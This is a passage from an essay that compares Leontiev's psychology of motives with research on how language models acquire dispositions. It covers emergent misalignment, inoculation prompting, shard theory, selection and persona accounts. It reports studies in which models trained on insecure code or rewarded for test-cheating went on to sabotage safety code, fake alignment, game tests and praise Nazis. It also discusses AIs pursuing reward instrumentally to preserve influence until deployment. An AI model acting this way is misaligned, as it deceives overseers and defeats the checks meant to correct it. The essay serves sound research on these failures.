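| 4–5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5–6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 6–7 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Istomina argued that the game gives the child a reason to make remembering an aim, since a child who forgets the list cannot do the shopping. In the other condition, remembering has no use that a young child can see.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Jennifer Weissberg and Scott Paris ran a similar comparison in the United States in 1986 and found that children remembered more in the lesson than in the game, the opposite of the original finding. In 1987 Wolfgang Schneider and Heidi Brun found no clear advantage for the game in Germany. In 2001, however, Jayanthi Mistry, Barbara Rogoff and Hannah Herman found that children recalled more when remembering had a practical purpose that made sense to them.

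One could reconcile these results by saying that a shopping game can distract children as well as give them a reason to remember, and that some children already see the point of a memory test. Leontiev could accept this, because his claim concerns the sense the task has for each child, not whether an adult calls it a game. But if we infer from better recall that a condition had more sense for the children, the theory fits every possible result. Testing it requires a separate measure of sense, taken before the memory test.

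Z. V. Manuilenko's experiment, also published in 1948, measured how long children could stand still in the pose of a sentry. In the figures usually quoted, children aged four to five lasted less than a minute when an adult told them to stand still, but more than four minutes when they played the sentry in a game. Those aged five to six lasted about three minutes without the game and about nine with it, and those aged six to seven about 11 and 12. The purpose therefore seems to have mattered most while the ability was still developing, although the other players may also have helped by watching the sentry.

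Even the original results support only part of Leontiev's claim, because they concern how well children perform while they have a purpose. Nobody checked whether the children who had played shops or sentries later wanted different things from the others, so neither experiment shows that the purpose of an act affects which motive forms.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

Language models allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can train two copies on the same output and change only the request. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary help with programming and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The models then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent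 misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance.

The control experiment kept the insecure code but had users ask for it, for instance because they were teaching a course on security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeat the original researchers' suggestion that when a user asks for flawed code for a good reason, we don't need to assume bad intentions to explain why the assistant wrote it. This result looks much like Leontiev's homework problem, since both sets of models learned to write the same code but acquired different dispositions.

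Later work makes the result less clear. Nadaf examined the first update when a model with 14 billion parameters learned from identical code, presented either without explanation or as teaching material. The update on the unexplained code moved the model further towards misaligned answers in 69% of groups of test questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that both framings shared, and an update on harmless conversation pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more closely than either code update. After 375 steps, the models trained on unexplained code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version, so the stated teaching purpose did not make this model behave better.

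Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment with GPT-4.1. The trained models almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers put the same questions into a request about preparing class materials, the average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero with both kinds of request. With GPT-4o, the rate for the class-like requests was only 0.3%.

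The GPT-4.1 result is hard to explain by purpose. Requests about teaching brought out the misalignment that the teaching purpose was supposed to have prevented. If that purpose had made insecure code innocent for the model, such requests should have been especially safe.

A model can also learn to behave differently in different contexts when nobody has stated a purpose. In another experiment in the same study, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, and gave no reason for the poison. With poisonous recipes making up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, so the subject of fish was enough to separate the two kinds of behaviour.

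### Cheating that spreads, and the prompt that contains it

Betley's models learned from examples that someone else had written. Leontiev was interested in what people learn from their own actions, and reinforcement learning is closer to this because the model produces the behaviour itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about ways to cheat, such as ending a program before any test can fail. They then trained the models on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where the cheats worked.

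The models learned to cheat and began to do harmful things that the training had not rewarded. They cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. In one test, a model working on code for AI safety research tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues recount that further safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

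The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

Two papers had introduced the technique the month before. In one, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When they used a training prompt describing the model as always speaking Spanish, it learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. When they used one describing it as always capitalising its responses, it learned Spanish but hardly used capitals. The researchers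 then reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four unwanted habits: writing code that passes only the visible tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users who are wrong, and writing toxic replies. Suitable prompts reduced each habit without much loss of the skills the researchers wanted. Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well.

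Not every attempt has succeeded. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models cheated consistently but became broadly misaligned only in some tests and some runs. Average misalignment was highest with the prompt that asked the model to hack, the opposite of what Anthropic found. In a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the data were too noisy to show much about inoculation. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained with inoculation prompts rarely corrected a user's mistake, so a model that stops flattering users has not necessarily learned to tell them the truth.

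### Why an evil purpose works as well as a good one

Leontiev's account has trouble explaining all the results of inoculation prompting. It seems to fit the basic result, in which the cheating stays the same, the prompt gives it a different purpose, and the model acquires a different disposition. But if an act's purpose determines which motive forms, then writing insecure code as a malicious assistant should produce a malicious model. Instead, the malicious purpose protected the models much as the teaching purpose had.

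A follower of Leontiev could reply that in both cases the model's real purpose is to follow the instruction. A child who plays a robber does not become a thief, because the sense of the robbery comes from the game. This reply is reasonable, but it means that what matters is the request for the behaviour, not the purpose named in the prompt. There is a plainer way to explain why a request would help.

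Fine-tuning on an example raises the probability of its text, as a policy-gradient update with a positive advantage does. In the earlier case of two actions, the gradient for the chosen action's score was one minus that action's probability. Suppose the model chooses between flawed and sound code, and ordinarily writes flawed code with a probability of 0.05. The gradient is then 0.95. If a prompt about malice raises the probability to 0.90, the gradient is only 0.10, so the first update is much smaller. To make flawed code 99% likely, training has to raise its score relative to the score for sound code by about 7.5 without the prompt, but by only 2.4 with it. Because the prompt already supplies most of the increase, training changes the model less, and less of a change remains when the prompt is removed.

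If this explanation is right, a prompt should inoculate better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found such a relationship, with correlations of 0.57 in two cases and 0.69 and 0.90 in two others. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt that resembled an effective one but did not mention flawed code, and it did not reduce emergent misalignment. A comment by a member of one of the projects, in the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, also supports this explanation. He had at first thought that the technique worked by making the cheating consistent with the instructions, but came to think that it works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so that training creates no pressure to strengthen the tendency to cheat.

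*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small set of extra weights, which the developer attaches during training and removes afterwards. These weights produce the unwanted trait without giving the model any reason why it might be acceptable. If they work as well as a prompt, such a reason cannot be essential to the effect.

However, the explanation does not fit every case. In one model that Wichers and colleagues used, none of the prompts brought out cheating before training, yet they still reduced it afterwards. In another, a prompt containing an example of cheating inoculated well, although it had brought out no cheating before training. Something other than the probability of cheating must have contributed.

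### Beliefs, characters and cues

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports the experiment that best separates a belief about an act from an instruction given while the model performs it. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as good because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and continued to do so when the researchers argued against it. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were incorrect, so it could pass them only by cheating.

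The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, although they should have if the sense of cheating depended on what the model believed about it. On a combined scale of misalignment, models that had read the documents and learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not read them. The documents themselves caused some misalignment before the reinforcement learning began, so the training did not produce the whole difference. A prompt that called cheating acceptable, however, kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never cheated.

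The result is also hard to explain if only the amount of change matters. The documents made the model learn to cheat sooner, so cheating should have required less change and spread less to other behaviour, but it spread more.

A follower of Leontiev might say that the model learned the public meaning of reward hacking from the documents, but that the personal sense it had for the model did not change, just as a child can know that homework is a duty without caring about it. This describes the result well, but we could not have predicted from the theory that 56,000 documents would add only knowledge while a short prompt would change the personal sense. One might have guessed the reverse, since training on the documents changed the model's weights and the prompt was only a temporary instruction.

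Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad character, and that the documents were too weak to break the link. They tested this by creating a new link, using roughly 19,000 documents they wrote describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After a model trained on these documents had learned to cheat, it was significantly more likely to give reasons based on consequences when answering ethical questions. Learning to cheat without training on the documents had no such effect. These experiments used one model and one training environment, so other models may respond differently.

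The new link suggests that a model learns from its own behaviour what kind of character it is supposed to be, which is close to the theory that training selects a persona. Nadaf provides more direct evidence. Before any harmful training, he gave a model the same answers to read twice, presented first as the words of a reckless speaker and then as those of a cautious one. He then identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that distinguished the two speakers. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so broad misalignment may have been absent only because the model learned nothing from the fine-tuning.

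This explanation can account for the teaching experiment without assuming that the model has a purpose of its own. Flawed code is evidence of a careless or malicious author when nobody asked for it, but of a helpful one when it is for a class. The explanation can also cover a result from harmless training data. Tan and colleagues found that models trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, became somewhat misaligned, and that the prompt about malice reduced this too. They suggest that the model had taken the odd tastes as a sign of bad intentions.

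Some of the benefit may be unrelated to purposes or characters. If every training example contains the same prompt, a model can learn to behave a certain way only when that prompt is present, which Riché and Warncke call conditionalization. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, they found that even fixed, arbitrary prompts can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Rephrasing the prompts during training weakened this effect and brought back some of both the unwanted and the wanted behaviour.

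If the model responded to the purpose, reversing the purpose should reverse the effect, but in two studies it often did not. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers based on Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but did so almost every time with the original one. Many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, although the rates varied greatly between models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same with an invented word as the signal. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still brought out the misbehaviour.

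*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity that different prompts produce in models. Prompts that produced activity similar to the training prompt's were better at reviving the suppressed behaviour. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did, so the models were not simply matching words. A network may represent a sentence and its negation similarly because they have the same subject, even though they mean opposite things.

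Conditionalization cannot be the whole explanation either. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* describes experiments on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, in which strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%. Prompts that described the trait did better than placebos, and some of the protection remained when the prompt was still present during the test. If the prompt had only made the misalignment conditional on its presence, leaving it in place should have removed the protection.

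The evidence most favourable to Leontiev comes from models that wrote down a reason before they acted. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that presented this as a kind of game. When the training examples contained no reasoning, the model later gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time with the prompt present. The rate was 3.1% when the examples included reasoning that another model had written before giving the wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the reasoning connects the wrong answer with a harmless purpose, such as doing what the user wants. Leontiev likewise thought that an action requires a person to see how its aim relates to the motive behind it.

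But the rate was only 6.3% even when the researchers removed the reasoning from those examples and left just the answers. The stated purpose can therefore explain at most the fall from 6.3% to 3.1%. We would expect some reduction even if the purpose had no effect, because reasoning that ends in a decision to answer wrongly makes the wrong answer more probable, which leaves training less to change.

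## Shard theory and other accounts of learned values

The simplest explanation of inoculation prompting used only an update rule and whatever the network was computing when the update came, without appealing to purposes. Shard theory tries to explain values in general, including human ones, in similar terms. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, whose argument about reward appeared earlier, set it out in September 2022. They argued that human learning is the only known process that reliably produces minds that care about things in the world, and sometimes about each other, so anyone who wants an AI to care about such things should find out how people come to do so.

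### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions about the brain. The first is that most of its detailed wiring begins more or less at random, although genes fix the large-scale layout. A genome therefore can't install a fear of death directly, because it can't specify which neurons will come to represent death. The second is that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense or think next and corrects its errors, which gradually gives it a model of the world. The third is that fixed circuits deep in the brain issue rewards, which strengthen whatever thoughts and routines led to them.

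In shard theory, a "value" is any influence on decisions that depends on context, so a weakness for doughnuts counts as one. The main example is a baby whose genes have built a circuit that issues a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and drinks some. The reward strengthens a reflex of roughly the form "if there is a pouch in the middle of my view, reach for it". She can't yet do anything about a pouch behind her, because nothing in her brain represents it.

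Later she has a rudimentary model of the room, which includes a pouch behind her. She happens to turn round and sees the pouch, and the old reflex leads her to the juice. The reward now also strengthens turning round when she believes juice is behind her. After many such episodes, behaviour that began as a response to seeing juice has become a response to a belief about where it is. Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of influences a juice shard.

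Other shards form at the same time, for instance around friendly adults, and eventually two of them conflict. A baby who keeps turning between the juice and the adult gets neither, so settling on one plan earns more reward. By now she can also roughly predict where her movements will lead. Each active shard makes her more likely to choose the kind of plan it favours, which Pope and Turner describe as bidding.

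They give no formula for the bids, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Suppose the bids are scores that determine probabilities, as in the earlier example of going left or right. When the pouch is in sight, the juice shard gives the juice plan a score of 2 and the other shard gives the adult a score of 1. The baby goes for the juice with a probability of *e*^2 / (*e*^2 + *e*^1), or about 0.73. When the pouch is out of sight, the juice shard's score falls to 0.5 and the probability falls to 0.38, although the baby still knows where the juice is.

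The baby's juice shard favours plans that she expects to end in juice, not plans that she expects to set off the sugar circuit. This is because she came to care about juice before she knew about the circuit, just as Turner's robot came to care about trash before it knew about the button.

Pope and Turner used shard theory to explain some oddities of adult behaviour. Many people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but would not donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. On their account, most of the rewards that made people care about children came when a child was present, so the concern is strongest then. Some people also stay out of the sweets aisle in a supermarket so they don't give in to temptation. This makes sense if an influence that can plan ahead keeps them out of the context in which they would act on the craving. Someone with one fixed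 set of preferences would have no need to do this, because they could walk down the aisle without buying anything.

It is unclear how sophisticated a shard can be. Pope and Turner thought that most shards pursue outcomes only in the limited way that a bacterium or a thermostat does. But *Shard Theory*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong, describes shards in large networks that might be intelligent enough to negotiate with each other. It suggests that such bargaining could explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection changes their values. The theory needs something like these negotiating shards to explain deliberate choice.

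The 2022 statement left most of the consequences for AI to later work, but a network also starts with random weights, and reward also strengthens whatever was active beforehand. By the same reasoning, the network should end up with several influences on its behavior, each strongest in situations like those that produced it, rather than one goal that it pursues everywhere. The simulated mouse that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner fits this description. Supporters also concluded that the order of a system's experiences matters a great deal and its architecture much less, and that developers could reliably shape a system's values by choosing when to reward it.

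### Heredity, reflection and sunflowers

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory gives evolution too small a role. A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49, meaning that about half of the differences between people in a population were associated with genetic differences. Growing up in the same family typically made very little difference. The heritability of political values is about 0.40. Miller also thought that the argument about the fear of death would wrongly rule out other things genomes do, such as building a spine without being able to inspect the finished one.

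Turner answered this kind of objection by arguing that a trait can be heritable even if genes do not specify it, and that this could be true of values. Mathematical ability is heritable, but he thought that genes probably do not hard-code it. Genes might instead affect how neurons in some region first connect or how quickly those neurons learn, which would lead to differences in ability.

This is a fair reply to the heritability figures, which describe differences between people, not the mechanism behind them. It works less well against the finding about families. Siblings have the same parents rewarding them. If rewards shape values, a shared home should make siblings noticeably more alike. A shard theorist can answer that genes affect what each child notices and enjoys, so two siblings in the same house have different histories of reward. But then genes determine much of that history, and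 shard theory does not explain how.

Another complaint is that people choose goals deliberately and hold to them, and do not only follow whichever influence is strongest. One critic, a longtime computational neuroscientist, thought shard theory was therefore wrong about people, though right about networks trained by reinforcement learning. He expected it to fail for future AI systems too if developers gave them explicit goals. Another critic complained that supporters had neglected how rational agents emerge from collections of shards because they were so keen to rebut the picture of a perfectly rational agent.

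Pope and Turner had acknowledged much of this gap. They wrote that their account did not yet cover moral philosophy, imitation or the values people absorb from their culture. It also left out learned reinforcers, which are things that become rewarding because they regularly accompany reward. This omission matters most for a comparison with Leontiev, because learned reinforcers are the closest thing in the psychology of reward to his shift of motive. Shard theory explained how a baby comes to pursue juice, which contains sugar that was rewarding from the start, but not how a good mark becomes rewarding.

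Critics also asked what the theory rules out. Pope and Turner gave the example that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. This is false, and the theory gives no reason to expect it, because no ordinary history of reward would produce it. A reader then suggested such a history, in which people learn to be timid in wild nature and sunflowers remind them of it. When another reader asked how romantic jealousy forms, Turner said he didn't know, but speculated. To their credit, Pope and Turner also reported an experiment on pigeons that seemed to contradict their explanation of why people persist with failing projects, though they allowed that they might have applied their theory wrongly. But the theory is hard to refute if any contrary result can be explained that way.

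One supporter suggested a better test. People deaf from a fault in the ear and people deaf from a fault in the brain have similar experiences, so they should have similar values. Comparing them would at least separate the effects of experience from those of brain structure, provided the fault in the brain affected only hearing.

Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, and he had not confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real trained systems. In 2026 shard theory appears mainly as one of several hypotheses in other researchers' work. The most systematic comparison with its rivals starts from the end of training rather than the beginning.

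### Motives that survive selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motives would still be influential when training ends, however they arose. They call any computation that influences an AI's actions a cognitive pattern. A researcher could in principle measure a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change. Their main principle is that training favours patterns whose effects on behaviour cause training to strengthen them.

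Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score for the code from another model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent whose goal is to write correct code will do well, but one whose goal is to pass tests will do better because it will also pass the wrong ones.

Selection can overcome a head start, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose honest coding begins with nine times the influence of test-passing, but scores 0.8 to test-passing's 1.0, and each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its score. Test-passing then gains on honest coding by a factor of 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25 per round. After ten rounds they are about equal, and after twenty test-passing has nearly ten times as much influence. However, the calculation assumes that the agent tries both. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models finish training without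 some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, simply because they never tried them.

Very different motives can produce the behaviour that scores highest. An AI that wants reward will aim for it directly. An AI that wants to fill the distant future with paperclips may also aim for reward if it understands that it must score well to keep its influence until developers deploy it. A patchwork of narrow motives, such as one for passing tests and another for impressing the judge, can score equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a patchwork a kludge, and a collection of shards would be one.

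We cannot predict from high scores alone which of these motives training will produce. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add "implicit priors", considerations that make some motives more likely regardless of score. One is that a model may stay close to what it learned in pretraining. Another is that narrow habits take less computation than reasoning about distant consequences. But a single general motive may need fewer weights than dozens of narrow ones. It also copes better with new tasks, so varied training can favour it. Varied training can similarly favour reasoning about what a grader rewards.

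One of these considerations closely resembles Leontiev's shift of motive. Suppose an AI pursues reward only as a means to some distant end. If the two goals never call for different actions during training, the computations concerned with the distant end make no difference to the AI's behavior. Those computations may gradually disappear, leaving an AI that pursues reward for its own sake. In Leontiev's account, by contrast, the shift occurs when the result of the action becomes more significant to the person than the original motive.

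Disuse alone might not make a computation fade. A policy-gradient update doesn't directly change a computation that never affected an action, so the computation would fade only if something else weakened it, such as a penalty on large weights or new learning that overwrote it.

Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a case where their approach would not help much. Suppose a model tries a cheat early in training, receives a few penalties and never tries it again. A subtler version would earn more reward, but the model won't find it. If most motives form this way, each step depends on earlier ones, and we can't predict much about which motives will form from knowing which score best. Shard theory expects values to form this way, so the two accounts disagree mainly about how thoroughly training explores the alternatives.

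A larger omission is that the model leaves out the effects of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motives, according to a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026). The follow-up also notes that cultural change explains much of human motivation better than natural selection does, and predicts that the same will be true of AI systems once they can work coherently for long enough to pass things on to each other. Leontiev would have agreed about people, since he thought that human needs develop through what societies produce.

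### Choosing a character

Language models learn much of the relevant culture before they receive any reward. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a view that many researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had already discussed. To predict text well, a model has to learn how different kinds of people and characters behave, including fictional AI systems. Later training then refines one character, the Assistant, which answers users. To predict how a training example will change the model, one should ask what sort of character would give that response to that request.

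In probabilities, the idea is that

new probability of a character = (old probability × probability that this character would give the response) / (the same product, summed over all characters)

Suppose a model starts by giving the Assistant a 2% chance of being malicious. A malicious Assistant would slip a flaw into someone's code half the time, and a helpful one 1% of the time. Training on one example of unrequested flawed code raises the chance of malice from 2% to about 50%. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of Assistant would supply it equally often, so the chance would stay at 2%. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. However, they think it goes too far to treat training as only this sort of updating.

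Some of their evidence comes from models that learned facts about a character without seeing any examples of its behaviour. In a 2023 experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. In another case, researchers wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4 and stopped just before it mentioned a secret goal. The model continued with a wish to make paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

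Other evidence suggests that training does more than choose a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task the model tends to choose, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained-only version typically gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's message as well as its own replies.

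Marks and colleagues also note that networks can learn to play chess and Go from reward alone, with no human characters to imitate. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that do not come from any persona. *From personas to intentions* objects that most research on personas describes how models behave but does not look for evidence that would distinguish between explanations of their motives.

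A more basic limitation of the persona account, as a rival to Leontiev's, is that it does not explain how motives arise. It can explain how an assistant acquires a malicious or kindly motive, but it assumes that such motives already exist in the text because people formed them or invented characters who had them.

### Values taken from other people

In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) try to explain how a society shapes what its members want. They distinguish a person's reward function, which represents what the person finds desirable in itself, from the transition function, which represents what leads to what. They focus on changes in the reward function, such as coming to like chocolate. Learning that the fridge contains chocolate, by contrast, changes the transition function.

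One way a means can become an end is through conditioned reinforcement, which shard theory left out. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water repellent, as Adams and Dickinson had done with their rats' food. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, and the rats pressed it repeatedly. Since the rats no longer wanted sugar, Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the cue had become an end in itself rather than a means to sugar.

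This is better evidence for something like Leontiev's shift than anything yet found in trained networks, but it has two weaknesses. The cue happened to the rats, whereas Leontiev described a change in the aim of a person's own action. The cue may also have kept its earlier value because nothing had happened since to correct it, an explanation similar to the calculation about homework. Animals usually lose interest in such cues when nothing desirable follows them for long enough, so a longer test would help show whether the cue had become an end in itself.

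Rigoli and Lennon's other route is imitation. In one study, giving children aged three to five a plastic disc for correct answers on a task did not improve their performance. After the children saw others receive discs, the discs did improve it. The children may have inferred that the others wanted discs and come to want them too. Or they may have wanted to do well and concluded that a disc was a sign that they had. Rigoli and Lennon see the same difficulty when someone copies a famous person's haircut. The imitator may have come to like the haircut or may only want some of the fame.

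People's society shapes which rewards they receive and whom they imitate. Rigoli and Lennon give the example of a serf in medieval France whose lord punishes disobedience. The serf comes to value obedience for its own sake. The serf also sees other serfs obey, and is more likely to copy them than to copy nobles, who seem a different sort of people. When society changes, new rewards and punishments change people's values, while imitation slows the change. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, labour was scarce and peasants could bargain for more. Some historians think this led them to want freedom, and point to the revolts that followed.

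Colas, Karch and colleagues want to build machines that learn from other people in a similar way (*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, 2022). An autotelic agent invents its own goals and practises reaching them. The designer gives it a general interest in novelty or in its own progress. An agent that learns only from the physical world tends to set itself narrow goals, such as making its camera image match one it has seen before. Drawing on Vygotsky, Colas and colleagues propose that the agent should also learn from what people say to it.

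The process begins when someone describes what the agent has just done, such as grasping something red. The agent learns which situations fit which descriptions, then learns to produce descriptions itself. This corresponds to Vygotsky's claim that children turn adults' speech into speech to themselves and eventually into silent thought. The agent can then recombine phrases to make goals it has never seen anyone achieve. IMAGINE, an earlier system by Colas and others, did this and explored more systematically as a result. Its goals reflected the categories people had used in their descriptions.

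Colas and colleagues also note that distant goals bring no immediate reward, so cultures supply closer ones, such as school grades, money and recognition. This is the situation of Leontiev's crying schoolchild seen from the teacher's side, but they do not discuss what happens if the child starts to care about the grade itself. Most of their agents keep a goal for only one episode. In Leontiev's terms, these goals are closer to aims than to motives, and the motive, if there is one, is the interest in novelty or progress that the designer built in.

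### Reward as evidence

Shard theory treats reward as a cause that strengthens whatever came before it. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a philosopher's talk at a symposium on reinforcement learning, treats reward as information. The talk starts from two demands on reward. It must be simple enough for a brain to produce from birth, because it teaches the brain everything else about value. It is also supposed to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

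Reward could be defined as the brain's innate response to things like food and injury. This definition is simple, but it implies that science and love are worth pursuing only for the sake of such responses, and that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced those responses. Science and love keep their importance if reward is instead the achievement of whatever a person wants for its own sake, such as proving a theorem. But people have to learn to want such things, and that learning would need a goal of its own.

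De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles. The mind tries to estimate a quantity called basic value, and reward signals are evidence about it, much as signals from the retina are evidence of how far away something is. The learning rule can stay the same as in the homework example.

A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, a reward of 1. If the mouse expected no reward from the sound and expects none after the cheese, a learning rate of 1 raises the value of the sound from 0 to 1. The evidential view adds that the 1 is a reading of value, which may be wrong. Suppose an electrode always produces a reading of 10, whether or not anything valuable has happened. An agent that knows this learns nothing from the reading and has no reason to seek it out, just as someone who knows about an optical illusion no longer trusts it.

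This explains how knowledge alone can change what someone wants, which shard theory handles badly. Someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less, without any reward or punishment. But the comparison with illusions is less reassuring than it sounds, because a line in a familiar illusion still looks longer than it is. Similarly, people who know exactly how a drug produces its effect can still crave it.

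De Font-Reaulx also accepts that learning can go wrong when the signal is systematically misleading, for example when the true value is in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. It is hard to tell when this has happened, because basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation and need not correspond to anything in the world. The usual policy-gradient algorithm scales the update by the reward even if the network contains accurate information that the reward is spurious.

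On this view, a child who comes to care about marks has aimed at basic value all along and has revised an estimate of how valuable marks are. Leontiev thought the child had acquired a new motive, a kind of shift that never happens on this view.

### How the accounts compare with Leontiev's

| Account | Starting point | What does the forming | Role of other people | Role of understanding | How conflicts are settled |
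|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontiev | Needs without definite objects | Activity, in which needs meet objects and results gain significance | They supply objects, demands and a place in society | Essential: the person must see how an aim relates to a motive | By a hierarchy of motives |
| Shard theory | Simple reward circuits and mostly random wiring | Reward strengthens computations active before it | Mainly sources of reward | Matters if it affects what is active before reward | By the strength of bids in the present context |
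| Selection account | Many possible motives, some likelier than others | Training favours motives that lead to high scores | Developers set the reward and test the result | Lets an AI pursue reward as a means to distant ends | By which motives gain influence in training |
| Persona account | Characters learned from text | Training examples act as evidence about the Assistant | They wrote the text and choose the examples | Determines what an act implies about a character | By what the character would probably do |
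| Cultural incentive learning | Innate rewards and punishments | Association with rewards, and imitation | Models to imitate, within a social structure | Needed to infer what others want | By comparing the values of expected outcomes |
| Reward as evidence | Innate signals and a quantity to estimate | Revision of estimates of value | No special role | Can correct a misleading signal directly | By comparison on a single scale of value |
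| Autotelic agents | A built-in interest in novelty or progress | Practice, and language learned from others | They describe, explain and suggest goals | Language lets the agent imagine new goals | By the built-in interest |

In most of these accounts, as in Leontiev's, values come from a history of acting, and a learner need not end up valuing the reward that shaped it. But the similarity is loose. In the persona account, other people did much of the relevant acting and then wrote about it. Children could acquire a value by watching, in Rigoli and Lennon's account. Under the selection account, a system may come to value reward itself if nothing in training or in the priors prevents it.

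Leontiev's account and shard theory differ most clearly in the case of the child who cried over an untidy page. Leontiev explains the tears by what a good mark had come to mean to the child. The child knows what marks are for, sees that parents and teachers care about them, and has become a pupil who is expected to do good work. In shard theory, these facts can shape a value only through what the child's brain is computing when a reward arrives. The reward strengthens the thoughts that got the child through the exercises, whether those were about playing outside or keeping the page neat.

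The two explanations often agree, because a child who understands what a mark means is likely to think about it while working. They differ when the understanding comes later. A child might finish the page thinking only about play, then learn the next day, from a parent's delight, how much the mark matters. Leontiev could say that the result became significant at that moment. A shard theorist would have to treat the parent's delight as a new reward that strengthens whatever the child is thinking then, or explain how it could reinforce the previous evening's work.

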